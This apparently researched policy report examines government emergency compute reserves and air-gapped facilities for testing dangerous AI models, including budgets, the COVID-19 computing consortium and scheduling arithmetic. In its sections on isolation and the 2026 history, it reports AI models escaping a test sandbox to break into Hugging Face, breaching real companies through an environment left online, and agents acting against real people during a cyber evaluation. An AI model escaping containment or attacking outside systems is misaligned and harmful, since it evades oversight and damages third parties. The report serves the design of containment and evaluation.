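# Government compute reserves for emergencies and isolated facilities for testing dangerous AI models

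## What compute reserves and isolated testing facilities are

A compute reserve is computing capacity that a government owns or already has the right to use in an emergency. An isolated testing facility is a site where people test an AI model with tightly restricted connections to outside networks, or none, usually before the developer releases it. Governments want reserves so that hurricane forecasters, epidemiologists or cyber defenders don't have to wait for computers in a crisis. They want isolated facilities so that a model capable of hacking can't break into outside computers while people test it for that ability. Most of the plans, exercises and budget requests for either come from the United States, though Britain funds its testing institute far more generously than the United States funds its own.

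### Compute, weights, and running a model

"Compute" means the capacity that AI models need to work. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed its components in a letter to the leaders of Congress: specialized chips, data centers, energy infrastructure and technical operators. The chips, known as accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than ordinary processors. People often measure capacity in H100s, a widely used accelerator made by Nvidia. A data center is a building that houses the chips along with storage and networking equipment, and it uses a lot of electricity and cooling water.

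A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. The final numbers are called the model's weights. Running the model means loading the weights onto accelerators and giving it a task. Because the weights are files, anyone who has a copy can run the model.

A government can test an AI model with far less hardware than it takes to train one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to enlarge the US government's model-testing body, cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would need only 128 to 512 top-end GPUs. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 GPUs. The estimate dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer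 models take more computing power to run than many experts expected, so testing may now need more than 512 GPUs, though still far fewer than training. Serving a model to thousands of analysts at once, as a reserve might have to do in a crisis, would take more hardware than testing it.

### A reserve and a testing site in practice

Suppose a national laboratory's supercomputer spends most of the year on climate and materials research, and a hurricane is three days from the coast. Under an agreement the laboratory signed years earlier, a designated official releases the machine for emergency work, a decision called activation. The operators suspend the jobs already running, which engineers call pre-emption, and storm modelers use the machine until the danger passes. The machine is a reserve because of the agreement, the trained staff and the official's authority to clear it, not because of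 its hardware. The *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy, concluded from the pandemic that having advanced computers "is not sufficient on its own".

At an isolated testing facility, government testers might examine a model that a developer has finished but not yet released. The developer would give them a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of its refusals and filters removed. The testers would load it onto a few hundred accelerators in a guarded building whose machines have no network connection to the outside (an air gap). They would then instruct it to attack a mock company network, so that a successful attack would not harm a real one.

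The isolation in that example keeps the model from acting outside the building and protects its weights from theft. A site can do one of these well and the other poorly. For example, a laptop with its network card removed contains a model quite well but does little to prevent theft. RAND, an American research organization, grades protection against theft on a scale whose highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand the most capable state attackers.

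### Why the two belong together

Both uses require computing capacity that is secure, under government control and in place before it is needed. Lehane asks for compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control", which would also describe a testing site. His example is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because Venado was already there, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 on it for national security work while o3 was still a frontier model. Lehane's employer would gain from government demand for machines that run its models, which is a reason for some skepticism about his account of the shortage.

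Other sources also describe the shortage. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, found that high-security AI compute "barely exists". In 2025 US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer said this was more than he knew of anywhere else on the Defense Department's classified networks. Commercial firms were by then building sites with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A New York Times report, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), described a lack of current chips that hampered the CIA and the National Security Agency in both testing and using the newest versions of ChatGPT.

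The gap is hard to close because AI capabilities and chips can advance considerably in the time it takes to build a secure site. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year. Mahmood proposes a shared secure site with at least 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, and calls a timeline of "perhaps as brief as 18 months" ambitious. At a five-month doubling time, cyber capability would grow about twelvefold in the 18 months before the site opened.

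That arithmetic is rough, since a doubling on a test scale need not mean a doubling of danger. The 18-month figure is also at the optimistic end, because Mahmood takes it from commercial construction, where security rules are looser. Under the Federation of American Scientists' phased plan for a much smaller SL5 site, construction would begin only 12 to 18 months after the go-ahead, because security research and procurement come first. A facility planned around today's models is therefore likely to open when the models it needs to test are ones that did not exist during planning.

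Developers can narrow the gap by slowing down, and to some extent they have. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. But a government can hardly plan construction around such pauses, because the company decides how long they last.

### What a reserve is not

Public research computing resembles a reserve, and people sometimes call it one. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) call CalCompute, a proposal in a California bill, a "public AI compute reserve", though their subject is everyday access for organizations that produce public goods. Canada also aims to build a large public supercomputing system for researchers and innovative firms through its *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports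 in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the US agency is setting up a center to widen researchers' access to computing. Companies have pledged credits and software tools to a federal program that applies AI to science, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The White House did not specify over what period the firms would deliver them.

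All of these programs normally serve scientists. To turn one into a reserve, a government would have to add a right to interrupt the scientists' work in an emergency. Roughly this was improvised in 2020, when other research waited while the computers were used to study COVID-19.

Storing chips in a warehouse would be a mistake, although the official analogies encourage it. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research across agencies, models its reserve on the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies. Lehane prefers the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a model, but grants that there are distinctions. Those distinctions matter. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip runs only in data centers with very large power supplies and specialized liquid cooling, so stored chips are useless without such a building, which takes longer to obtain than the chips. Chips also become outdated.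 In May 2026, the newest versions of ChatGPT required Grace Blackwell, though Anthropic's Mythos model could still run, less efficiently, on the previous generation. And nobody can save up computing time, so leaving an accelerator idle one month provides no extra hours the next.

The National Science and Technology Council made better comparisons, to the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. These are crewed ships and aircraft that carry ordinary traffic until the military calls on them.

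An ordinary cloud contract does not secure a reserve, because it only lets an agency rent machines that the provider has. US intelligence agencies had such an arrangement, mainly with Amazon Web Services, but still ran short of computing power because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build facilities for the current chips. The provider could not simply lend them commercial machines, because classified data centers are physically separate and follow stricter security rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that companies cannot quickly convert other sites for classified use. A contract could secure a reserve if it guaranteed specific capacity and gave the government priority.

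### What an isolated facility is not

A sandbox is software that limits what a program can access on its computer. Developers use sandboxes constantly, and for weak models they are often sufficient. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now advises against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and has put two further barriers around its research systems. Virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer in software, separate the model's work from the real machine. Network and cloud perimeters cut the entire computing cluster off from the internet.

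A perimeter of that kind comes close to an isolated facility, but it works only while people configure it correctly, whereas an air-gapped facility has no outside connection to misconfigure. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models breached real companies because a testing partner's environment had stayed online by mistake, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

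Isolation can be partial, and testers sometimes want less of it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Some of the agents then acted against real people. After a pause, the institute resumed most testing with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

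A tester can also use a developer's public interface, sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's servers. This is cheap, and the weights never leave the company, but the model's filters are normally switched on. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some evaluations need full access to the weights. Others involve material, such as nuclear weapons design, that no agency would send to a company's servers. For both kinds, the government has to host the model itself. It then has a model worth stealing, so the proposal calls for SL5 protection and warns that without it the testers could not responsibly hold the weights.

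### The main actors

- NITRD runs the pilot office for a US computing reserve, whose members include the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.
- The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, whose supercomputers are the obvious raw material for a reserve.
- The Pentagon wants secure data centers of its own and has requested $29.5 billion for them and the machines inside, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.
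- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models with 20 to 30 full-time staff and, as of March 2026, no regular annual appropriation.
- UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes.
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers hold the weights that testers want to examine.
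- Amazon Web Services runs most of the classified cloud on which US intelligence agencies use AI.

### From the pandemic to 2026

The compute reserve began as a proposal to use supercomputers in disasters. In March 2020, governments, companies and universities pooled their computers for coronavirus research in the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The October 2021 blueprint proposed a permanent successor, the National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR), for emergencies from wildfires to chemical spills. It barely mentioned AI, listing machine learning last among useful tools.

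Progress afterwards was slow. In 2024 the reserve still lacked formal policies and procedures, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. IDA researchers held a tabletop exercise that August, and a workshop followed in March 2025. Cohen and Patel's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024) describes the exercise.

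By then a second group had started asking for government compute because of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal combined an air-gapped testing site with a suggestion that CAISI look to the NSCR for extra capacity in an AI crisis. Mahmood's brief, the Pentagon's request, the $9 billion for the intelligence agencies and Lehane's letter of 26 May followed in 2026. The meaning of "reserve" also changed. The 2021 plan was for shared machines that would be reassigned in an emergency, while the newer requests are mostly for dedicated machines that security agencies would use every day. Those machines would be busy when a crisis came, so they could serve as a reserve only if someone had already written rules for clearing them.

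Support for isolating AI models grew after the break-in at Hugging Face. Within weeks, cybersecurity experts said in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that ordinary network restrictions might no longer contain the strongest models. In October an open letter asked organizations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to disconnect them from the internet. UA.News' *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet* listed the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and by 19 October InfoCom counted 499 names. The letter treats disconnection as the initial default, so a model could be reconnected later. In November OpenAI wrote that the responsible course for now is to train its own frontier models with no live internet access.

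## What governments would need extra computing power for in a crisis

People who want a compute reserve have very different emergencies in mind. A hurricane forecaster needs a supercomputer for a few days, while an intelligence agency at war might need a classified data center for months. Hardware that suits one may be useless to the other.

### Disasters and epidemics

Forecasters simulate a storm by dividing the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculating how air, heat and moisture move between them in short time steps. A finer grid captures more of the storm but takes much more computing. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and requires time steps half as long, so the work increases about eightfold. Forecasters also have to run the simulation dozens of times in only hours, from slightly different starting conditions, to see how far the predicted tracks spread.

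The US National Weather Service already has supercomputers for daily forecasting, so a reserve would mostly help answer related questions, such as which streets will flood or where a wildfire's smoke or a chemical plume will drift. Modelers at national laboratories and universities would do most of that work.

In an epidemic, epidemiologists need answers within days. They simulate a population of millions, person by person, under policies such as closing schools, and repeat the simulations many times because they don't yet know how contagious the disease is. Chemists can use the same machines to search for compounds that might disable a virus, as some did through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, but the search takes weeks and laboratory tests have to follow.

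Many of these simulations need high-precision arithmetic, but chip designers build AI chips mainly for speed at low precision. A reserve full of the newest AI chips could therefore be poorly suited to simulating hurricanes. AI weather models suit those chips, but running them takes so little computing power that forecasters would hardly need a reserve.

### A large cyberattack

Suppose attackers are exploiting unknown flaws in software that hospitals and power companies share. Defenders could run a frontier model as thousands of separate agents, each working on a different part of the code. Each agent would look for possible flaws in its part, write an input that might trigger one, and try it on an isolated copy of the program. If the input triggered the flaw, the agent would write a repair and rerun the program's tests. The agents hardly depend on each other, so doubling the accelerators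 roughly halves the search time, until human reviewers can't keep up with the repairs.

Governments would have only days or even hours to respond, because attackers can use similar models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic at first shared Mythos with only a few agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain, because the model was reportedly very good at finding and weaponizing software flaws. Lehane also describes a sharp increase from one model generation to the next in models' ability to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it.

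It's less clear that the government needs its own machines for this. Most of the code belongs to companies or is publicly available, so software makers could search it on commercial clouds. A government reserve would matter if the code or the intelligence about the attack is secret, or if commercial clouds are full. They sometimes are, as when Anthropic has had outages or rationed access during peak hours.

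A software fix also has no effect until someone installs it. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility. Most of the water systems that serve big clusters of data centers have very few IT staff and outdated control software, so AI agents could find flaws there far faster than anyone could fix them.

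### A dangerous model

A government might suddenly need to know what one model can do. Thieves might publish a model's stolen weights, or a company might discover that a model it has released gives good instructions for making a pathogen. Testers at CAISI or UK AISI would set the model hundreds of hacking or biology tasks. They would repeat each task, because results vary from run to run, and try different prompts and tools, because a clumsy setup makes a model look weaker than it is. Officials would want an answer within days so they could decide whom to warn and whether to ask the developer to withdraw the model.

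Testing AI models is probably one of the smaller needs, going by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of a few hundred GPUs. Extra GPUs would let testers run more tasks at once, but a task that takes the model ten hours would still take ten hours, and someone would still have to read the results. CAISI has a small staff, so a shortage of people would probably limit its testing before a shortage of GPUs did.

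### Losing a provider

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. An agency that loses its cloud provider needs somewhere else to continue its existing work, some of which can't wait long. US public bodies have documented more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which a system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security.

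Engineers protect a data center against failure by duplicating everything in it, including the power supply, cooling and AI hardware. They put the duplicate hundreds of miles away to protect against regional disasters. Doing this separately for every agency is expensive, so agencies could share one spare site, assuming they won't all need it at once. But US intelligence agencies mostly depend on Amazon, so an attack on Amazon could leave them all needing the spare site on the same day.

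Governments can also lose a provider through a dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use". Anthropic resisted, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain threat. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled asking himself what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the middle of a war. Michael would need a second model, with a contract to use it and staff who had already tried it out, because spare accelerators wouldn't solve this problem.

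### War and intelligence

In wartime, analysts use AI around the clock and at short notice to search intercepted communications, combine reports from many sources and identify possible targets. Demand can grow quickly, as it did during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System software in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days. He said in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* that network use quadrupled and AI agents processed 894 million tokens a day. A token is a piece of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than a word.

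The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American policy organization, reports that over the same 38 days, classified workloads grew 89% month over month and daily tokens grew 4,425%, to a peak of 20 billion. That peak is about 22 times Stanley's figure. Stanley counted only agents' work and may have given an average, which could explain some of the difference. The organization also had a reason to choose the most striking number, because it is campaigning for a Strategic Compute Reserve.

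Neither account includes an operation that failed for lack of chips. Stanley feared trouble keeping up with demand later on, and the retired Air Force general David Deptula likewise made a prediction when he warned that a shortfall in storage and computing "could be catastrophic". Demand multiplied within weeks during the war, and the machines apparently handled it.

### How many accelerators a surge would take

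The load of 20 billion tokens a day works out to an average of about 231,000 tokens a second. If one accelerator handles 1,000 tokens a second, that would take about 230 accelerators. Demand varies over the day, and a peak of three times the average would take about 700.

The weakest assumption is the speed of 1,000 tokens a second. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (learned number) it uses, so a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time would need 400 billion operations per token. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work, but an operator might get 40% of that in practice, or 400 trillion. Dividing 400 trillion by 400 billion gives 1,000 tokens a second.

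This is plausible for text that the model reads. Writing is slower, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. Operators make up for this by serving many users together, which is harder on a small classified network with few users. Developers also don't usually publish the size of their frontier models, so the 200 billion is a guess. It makes sense to repeat the sum with a wide range:

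| Tokens per second per accelerator | Accelerators for the average load | Accelerators at three times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (larger model, or mostly writing) | about 1,160 | about 3,470 |
| 1,000 | about 230 | about 700 |
| 5,000 (smaller model, or newer chips) | about 46 | about 140 |

Running a large model also takes a minimum number of chips, however few people use it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy would need at least 13 chips. Every network that can't connect to the others needs its own copy. The 28 H100s that Central Command acquired in 2025 would hold two copies, with little memory left for users' data.

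Even the highest number in the table is under 4% of the 100,000 H100s that Mahmood proposes for a shared secure site, so the wartime load of 2026 alone can't justify a site that big. Its supporters have to expect much heavier use or have other work in mind, such as training models.

Governments might need extra computing power to search code for vulnerabilities. Suppose defenders wanted to check a billion lines of code, at about ten tokens a line, and their AI agents processed 100 tokens for every token of code as they reread it and tested attacks. The search would then involve a trillion tokens. If each accelerator processed 1,000 tokens a second, finishing in three days would take about 3,900 accelerators, more than five times as many as the busiest hours of the war. The factor of 100 is invented, and a thorough search could require far more processing.

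### What agencies asked for in 2026, and what Congress did

The clearest shortage was in the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for buildings that can power and cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The administration also redirected $800 million of existing money to buy capacity sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* lists an $82 billion request for the main national intelligence budget in fiscal year 2027, and the $9 billion equals about 11% of that.

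By the end of November, there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $9 billion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, which the president may not publish except in narrow circumstances. The House committee's version would "significantly increase" funding for access to frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, which gives no figure. Both are authorization bills, so agencies can't spend the money until Congress also appropriates it.

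Congress hadn't passed a full-year defense appropriation either, although the fiscal year had begun on 1 October. The government was running on temporary funding through 11 December, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Temporary funding usually continues existing programs at their previous levels, so most of the $9 billion had probably not arrived.

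The Pentagon's request was in worse trouble. Its $29.5 billion plan for secure data centers, called the "AI Arsenal", was meant to replace scattered clusters of GPUs. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a figure of $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which probably includes the Arsenal. The administration asked for the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. One part of it, $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", had no regular funding to use if reconciliation failed, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

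The whole reconciliation package came to $350 billion. Mesa reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026) that House Republicans proposed a version in July with only $60 billion for defense, and that the Senate did not vote on any version before the November elections. Republicans then lost control of both chambers, starting in January. Santaliz reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026) that by 19 November they had given up hope of passing the package. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, called reconciliation "dead" in a Breaking Defense story carried on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page.

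Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their regular defense bill, but this can't have covered much of the $46 billion AI request. According to the figures in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, munitions contracts, missile defense and the F-35 fighter account for about $56 billion of the money moved. Even if the rest all went to AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a third of the request.

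### OpenAI's letter and the Venado example

Lehane wrote to the leaders of Congress four days after The New York Times published its story about the $9 billion, and cited the story as evidence that the matter was urgent. He argued that a one-time payment wouldn't be enough to keep up with new models. He didn't propose a sum or a site, or say which agency should be in charge.

The letter reflects OpenAI's commercial interest by promoting two of its cybersecurity offerings, Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't cover the National Security Agency in May 2026, so more classified capacity could also bring the company a new customer. The argument about timing could still be right, and the intelligence agencies' troubles support it, but Congress should get its estimate of how much capacity to buy from someone outside OpenAI.

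His one worked example, the use of o3 on Venado at Los Alamos, supports his point about preparation, but the researchers there were doing national security research, not responding to an emergency. They also needed OpenAI's permission to run o3, however much hardware they had.

Venado also shows how quickly a reserve can become outdated. It uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, the generation before Grace Blackwell, so a machine that could run o3 in 2025 may not have been able to run the newest versions of ChatGPT a year later. This is presumably why Lehane wants capacity that is "refreshable". A government with a reserve would therefore have to pay for new hardware every few years.

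### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Stanley says it is, and the intelligence agencies' chip shortage supports him strongly for classified work in 2026. But the shortage was of accelerators in buildings cleared for secrets, and the agencies could have moved some problems to unclassified networks if they had accepted the risk of exposing classified information. Faster security approval of commercial buildings might therefore help as much as buying chips.

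An agency may have enough chips to run a model but lack permission to use it. Even with enough Grace Blackwell chips, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the agency to keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which runs on older chips, despite the Pentagon's designation. Her decision kept a frontier model available to the NSA while the new data centers were still months or years away. Stanley listed authorizations to operate software and connect it to military networks as "bureaucratic roadblocks" alongside computing capacity.

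In a crisis that AI itself causes, a shortage of staff would be a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, outlines seven such crises, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and failures of military systems that lead to unintended escalation. Most of the relevant experts work outside government, and federal hiring typically takes months. The institute proposes a reserve of experts who already have security clearances and contracts, so that agencies could call them up within days. The reserve would cost much less than a data center, and without it a government could have too few experts to use its accelerators in an emergency involving a dangerous model.

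In an epidemic, a lack of data can limit what modelers learn from simulations. Early in 2020, there were so few tests that modelers didn't know how many people had the coronavirus, and running their simulations on a faster computer couldn't fix that.

Money doesn't remove these delays quickly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, only 50% of its defense money had been committed to contracts or other obligations. A shortage of electricity can delay construction even after an agency has signed the contracts. The American Security Project calls limited power supply the most significant constraint on building data centers, and estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

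The case for more government compute is strongest for classified military and intelligence work, where demand has already jumped and agencies can't simply rent machines elsewhere. It is also fairly strong for a mass search of secret code. For storms, epidemics and urgent model tests, a government would probably gain more by signing agreements and clearing staff in advance to use existing computers.

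## How a reserve is activated, from trigger to stand-down

The main evidence on how quickly a government can redirect existing computers to crisis work comes from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Its founders had no procedure to follow in March 2020, and its members signed no contracts with each other. Researchers were using the computers nine days after the idea reached the White House.

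### The consortium's first weeks

On 17 March 2020 Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, proposed to the White House that supercomputer owners offer their machines free for coronavirus research. Jake Taylor, a White House science official, took charge of organizing this and aimed to launch by the following Monday. President Trump announced the consortium that Sunday, 22 March. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first research team applied on 24 March and started its project on 26 March. The consortium had received 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May.

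The organizers saved a lot of time by reusing the application system from XSEDE, a National Science Foundation program that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for time on research supercomputers. XSEDE's staff adapted the system for the consortium in about three days. The members agreed only to a short statement of intent to provide computers and expertise for free, at their own risk and without liability to each other. In the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* (2020), Taylor also credits the trust his office had built with computer owners while working on federal computing strategy. He had earlier spent three years setting up a comparable partnership for quantum technology.

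Research teams wrote three-page proposals for work that could have an effect within six months. Volunteer scientists judged how much each project might help, whether it was feasible, whether it needed a supercomputer and whether the team knew how to use one. A second committee, from the organizations that owned the computers, then matched the good proposals with machines. Finally, each team went through the owner's usual approval process and signed the owner's agreement. The organizers had expected this last step to be slow, but it typically took only a day or two because the owners gave these requests priority.

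The consortium couldn't order the computers' owners to free up capacity. Taylor describes it as a fast track into each owner's existing process, so the owners decided which other work to delay.

The consortium started with over 300 petaflops of computing capacity and grew within months to 43 members with over 600. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and on paper about 9,000 H100s could match the consortium's total for high-precision work. But the 600 petaflops were the combined capacity of the members' machines, not the amount researchers received. The consortium had no shared accounting system, so it had no overall data on usage. Taylor probably exaggerated in calling it the largest collection of processing power ever dedicated to a single topic, because the members' machines continued to do other work.

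### What the consortium achieved and what it cost

By March 2022 the consortium had reviewed over 200 proposals and supported more than 115 projects. A University of Tennessee team used a supercomputer and Google's cloud to predict which compounds would interfere with the virus. Laboratory tests then identified three already approved drugs that made the live virus less infectious, and two of the compounds went into clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University simulated airflow in a ventilator so that several patients with different lungs could share it, and applied to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorization. A team at the University of California San Diego forecast demand for hospital beds in each county, and California's health department published the model on its website.

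Brase and colleagues nonetheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". This admission is fairly credible because they helped run the consortium and wanted a permanent successor. Projects on basic biology and drug discovery did best, since their researchers already knew how to use supercomputers. Projects on patient care could have had a faster effect but were less successful, because their teams had less experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data, and had few links with doctors and emergency workers.

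Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve* makes the stronger claim that modeling the structure of the virus sped up vaccine development. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, the day before Gil contacted the White House, so the consortium can't have contributed to that vaccine's design. Such modeling may well have helped later vaccines, though none of the ten projects that Brase and colleagues highlight produced a vaccine.

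The National Science and Technology Council found that the improvised arrangement had significantly increased staff workloads and delayed other research, and worried about the effects on long-term competitiveness. Because the usage data are missing, it is difficult to say how much research the consortium displaced.

Without contracts, the consortium also had no way to protect trade secrets, so it accepted only research that the teams could publish. This rule probably kept out useful work by drug companies. In a large cyberattack, it would keep out almost all the relevant work, because defenders have to keep newly discovered flaws secret until they have fixed them. The organizers also contacted the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) too late. Those agencies could have told them which questions mattered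 most to hospitals.

### The procedure in the 2021 blueprint

The National Science and Technology Council's plan for the National Strategic Computing Reserve turns the improvised steps of 2020 into a standing procedure, with a small program office to run it:

1. Before any crisis, the program office writes criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve, prepares scenarios, and signs agreements with computer owners and federal agencies.
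2. When a crisis meets the criteria, the program office requests activation. It can also make a request in a crisis that nobody planned for, after consulting experts and emergency responders.
3. A separate federal body decides on the request. This body also approves the rules for dividing up the computers and makes sure that the reserve obeys privacy and security laws.
4. Researchers submit proposals that explain how ready they are, how much their work could help, which resources they need and how they will share the results.
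5. The program office works with the computer owners to match each suitable proposal with a machine.
6. Technical staff help the researchers get started, since even experienced users can lose days moving their software to an unfamiliar machine.
7. The program office keeps track of how much computing each project uses and what it achieves.
8. After the crisis, the program office returns the machines to normal work and records what went wrong.

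The reserve would also hold an exercise at least once a year so that computing center staff could get to know the epidemiologists and hurricane modelers who would use their machines.

Separating the request from the decision makes sense, because an office whose only job is to run a reserve has a reason to activate it often, and the researchers who lose their computing time need someone to take their side. But a second group of officials then has to meet and agree while the crisis gets worse. The blueprint doesn't name the body that would decide, set a deadline for its decision or give a threshold for any kind of emergency.

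Parts of the procedure would also be too slow for a storm. The consortium went from its first proposal to its first project in two days, which was unusually fast, but if a hurricane is three days from the coast, that would leave one day for modeling. For disasters that happen regularly, modelers could submit proposals, open accounts and test their software years in advance, leaving only the request and the decision for the emergency itself. NITRD lists "pre-approved access protocols" among its goals for the reserve.

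The publication rule is a bigger problem. Researchers would have to explain how they will release their data and code to the public, but under the same blueprint the reserve should also support cybersecurity, defense and other sensitive work. A team searching hospital software for flaws, for example, would help attackers by publishing its attack code. The reserve would need a second set of rules for secret or proprietary work, with different reviewers and probably different machines.

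The blueprint also leaves unclear whether computer owners could refuse to help. It offers them extra funding to join and says they must commit a much larger part of their machines during emergencies, but it also describes some of them as volunteering. The government asked for comments before writing the blueprint and received only seven. In one of them, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, argued that owners should not be able to opt out once their machine matches a need. If owners can decline during a crisis, officials can't know beforehand how much computing power the reserve will have.

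### How operators free a machine

A busy supercomputer has almost no idle accelerators and a line of jobs waiting to run. Software called a scheduler decides which job runs where. The least disruptive way to make room is to put the emergency job at the front of the line and let the running jobs finish. Many centers limit each job to a day or two. If every job runs for 24 hours and the starting times are evenly spread, about one twenty-fourth of the machine becomes free each hour. An emergency job that needs a quarter of the machine would then start after about six hours.

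Six hours is fast enough for drug discovery, and often for epidemics. It may be too long for a storm or a cyberattack, so in those cases the operators would pre-empt the running jobs. The scheduler can freeze a job in memory and continue it later, but AI jobs tend to fill the accelerators' memory and leave no room for the emergency work, so the scheduler usually has to evict them completely.

An evicted job loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of everything it needs to resume. Suppose a job on 1,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour. An eviction at a random moment comes on average half an hour after the last save, so the job loses about 500 accelerator-hours. If the scheduler gives a warning first, the job can save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

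Saving a checkpoint doesn't take long with fast storage. A training checkpoint includes the model's weights and other numbers that the training method needs, typically about 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that comes to 5.6 terabytes. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second can save that in about a minute, while one that writes 10 gigabytes a second would need a little over nine minutes.

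The table compares the options for a machine with 1,000 accelerators, all running 24-hour jobs.

| What the operators do | Time until the whole machine is free | Average work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Let running jobs finish | up to 24 hours | none |
| Give a ten-minute warning, then evict | about 10 minutes | almost none |
| Evict at once, with hourly checkpoints | a few minutes | about 500 accelerator-hours |
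| Evict at once, without checkpoints | a few minutes | about 12,000 accelerator-hours |

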